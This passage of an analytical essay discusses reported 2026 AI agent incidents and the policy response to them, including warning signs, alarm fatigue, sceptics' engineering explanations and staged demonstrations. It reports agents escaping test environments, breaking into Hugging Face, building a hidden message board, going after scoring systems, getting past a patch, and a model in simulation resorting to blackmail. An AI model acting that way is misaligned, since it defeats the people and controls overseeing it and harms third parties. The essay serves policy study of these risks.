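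Some of what happened at OpenAI over the summer fits this description. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, staff knew that agents had built a message board but let the test continue. CNAS quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

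But OpenAI's senior responders had never heard of the message board, so they can't have grown used to it. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy", for the way an organisation's divisions keep information from the people who make decisions, seems to explain the restart on 7 July better. It also needs a different remedy, because somebody just has to tell the decision-makers about the problem, whereas people who have grown used to a problem need an outsider to tell them it is one.

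OpenAI's 30-minute rule could help with both because it requires the people who want to continue to prove that the alarm is false. The burden of proof was reversed on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers who feared the effect of cold on the seals had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

The rule will work only if false alarms are fairly rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert on one run in 10,000, while one real case occurs each week. Staff will see 70 false alerts for every real one. After a month, most people would very quickly find an innocent explanation for each alert.

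The public can also tire of alarms. Headlines in August reported a record surge in loss-of-control incidents, when the July count had only returned to about its spring level. Polls show no sign of fatigue yet. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although the question doesn't distinguish concern about rogue agents from concern about electricity bills.

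Overselling a weak case can make people trust stronger ones less. Anyone who had asked a legislator to act on the 2025 shutdown experiments would have had to go back and qualify the claim when later tests pointed to confusing instructions. In the Hugging Face case, CNAS had explained that the agents were after the test answers, but METR later concluded that they had mostly been after the scoring system. The correction did not weaken CNAS's proposals, because mandatory reporting makes equal sense under either explanation, but it would have weakened a proposal to secure the test answers.

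### Were these ordinary engineering failures?

Some sceptics make a good case that the incidents of 2026 show only bad engineering. OpenAI told its agents to hack, turned off the filters, gave some agents days to work, set tasks that had no solution, and connected supposedly separate machines to one badly secured server. Any strong optimiser in that position will exploit whatever weaknesses it finds. The sceptics see no need to talk about swarms or motives, since anyone who knew the set-up could have predicted the result.

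They add that such talk does harm because it takes attention away from the people who configured the server and encourages lawmakers to look for exotic remedies instead of useful, ordinary ones, such as separate logins, sealed networks and tasks that somebody has checked. They can also cite the hundredfold drop in attacks under customers' settings and Anthropic's initial conclusion that its own incidents were mainly operational failures.

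Most of this is correct, but the fact that bad engineering caused the failure doesn't necessarily mean ordinary engineering will fix it. The July patch was an ordinary fix, and agents got past it within two days. Part of the fault was in the model, which had learned to probe its surroundings even on tasks as dull as setting the time on a social media post, and would do the same on another server. Anthropic has withdrawn its first conclusion.

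It isn't reassuring that the result was predictable. If agents behave this way because companies train them to succeed by almost any means, and companies keep doing more of that training with more capable models, we can predict worse incidents too. But the people who knew the set-up best didn't predict this one, since they restarted the test.

Future data could show whether the sceptics are right. If they are, agents in sealed environments with properly checked tasks should seldom try to get out, and better models shouldn't try more often. If they are wrong, agents will keep trying even where no attempt succeeds. Companies mostly publish escapes, so to test this they would also need to publish failed attempts and the number of runs.

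### Demonstrations as a substitute

A staged demonstration of dangerous behaviour hurts nobody, and researchers can repeat it and choose when to show it. It may also persuade some people better than a disaster would. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. They said they would raise this to 1 percent if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25 percent if a series of AI-caused disasters killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

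Under Bayes' rule, these sceptics would treat the test result as evidence about four times as strong as the disasters. Their answers make some sense, because the ability to resist shutdown bears directly on whether humans could lose control, while people can survive a disaster and feel that the system worked. But people are bad at predicting how they will react to 100,000 deaths.

So far, real incidents have done more than simulations to prompt safety measures. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail simulation made headlines, but as far as the public knows, no company stopped training because of it. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop training within weeks. A real incident isn't always enough, though, because hardly anyone noticed Claude Mythos Preview's escape a few months earlier. Unlike the escape, the break-in had a victim with its own records.

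Demonstrations would be harder to dismiss if the audience agreed beforehand on which results would justify action. A legislator might accept, for example, that if an agent can keep a hidden copy of itself running for a week under a company's real monitoring, the company should lose permission to run such agents without outside supervision. If the audience discusses this only after seeing the result, anyone who dislikes the conclusion can call the test contrived.

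Rerunning real incidents combines the realism of documented cases with the control of an experiment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put Mythos 5 back into copies of situations where it had already done harm. The researchers couldn't be accused of inventing these situations, and they could still change one detail at a time to look for the cause.

### Whether to wait

The researchers who set out the eight criteria conclude that nobody should wait for a warning shot, because even a clear one may not produce an adequate response. A warning shot mostly helps people who already have a proposal. The FRONTIER Act was ready two days after OpenAI's disclosure only because its authors had published a draft seven weeks earlier. A separate bill on AI incident reporting dates from 25 June.

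Waiting has some merit. Before May 2026, a legislator could easily have passed a law about the wrong danger, since few people would have named a software store as the top concern. A bad law is hard to repeal, and an unnecessary halt to AI development would delay medicines and many other benefits.

This is a good reason to delay drastic measures, but not simple ones. Checking training tasks for broken links, keeping transcripts and giving agents a way to report an impossible task take little effort and would be useful even if the worst fears are wrong. A halt would require major sacrifices, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence. But governments would need time to work out how to verify a halt and which evidence should trigger it, and they can start on both before deciding whether one is necessary.
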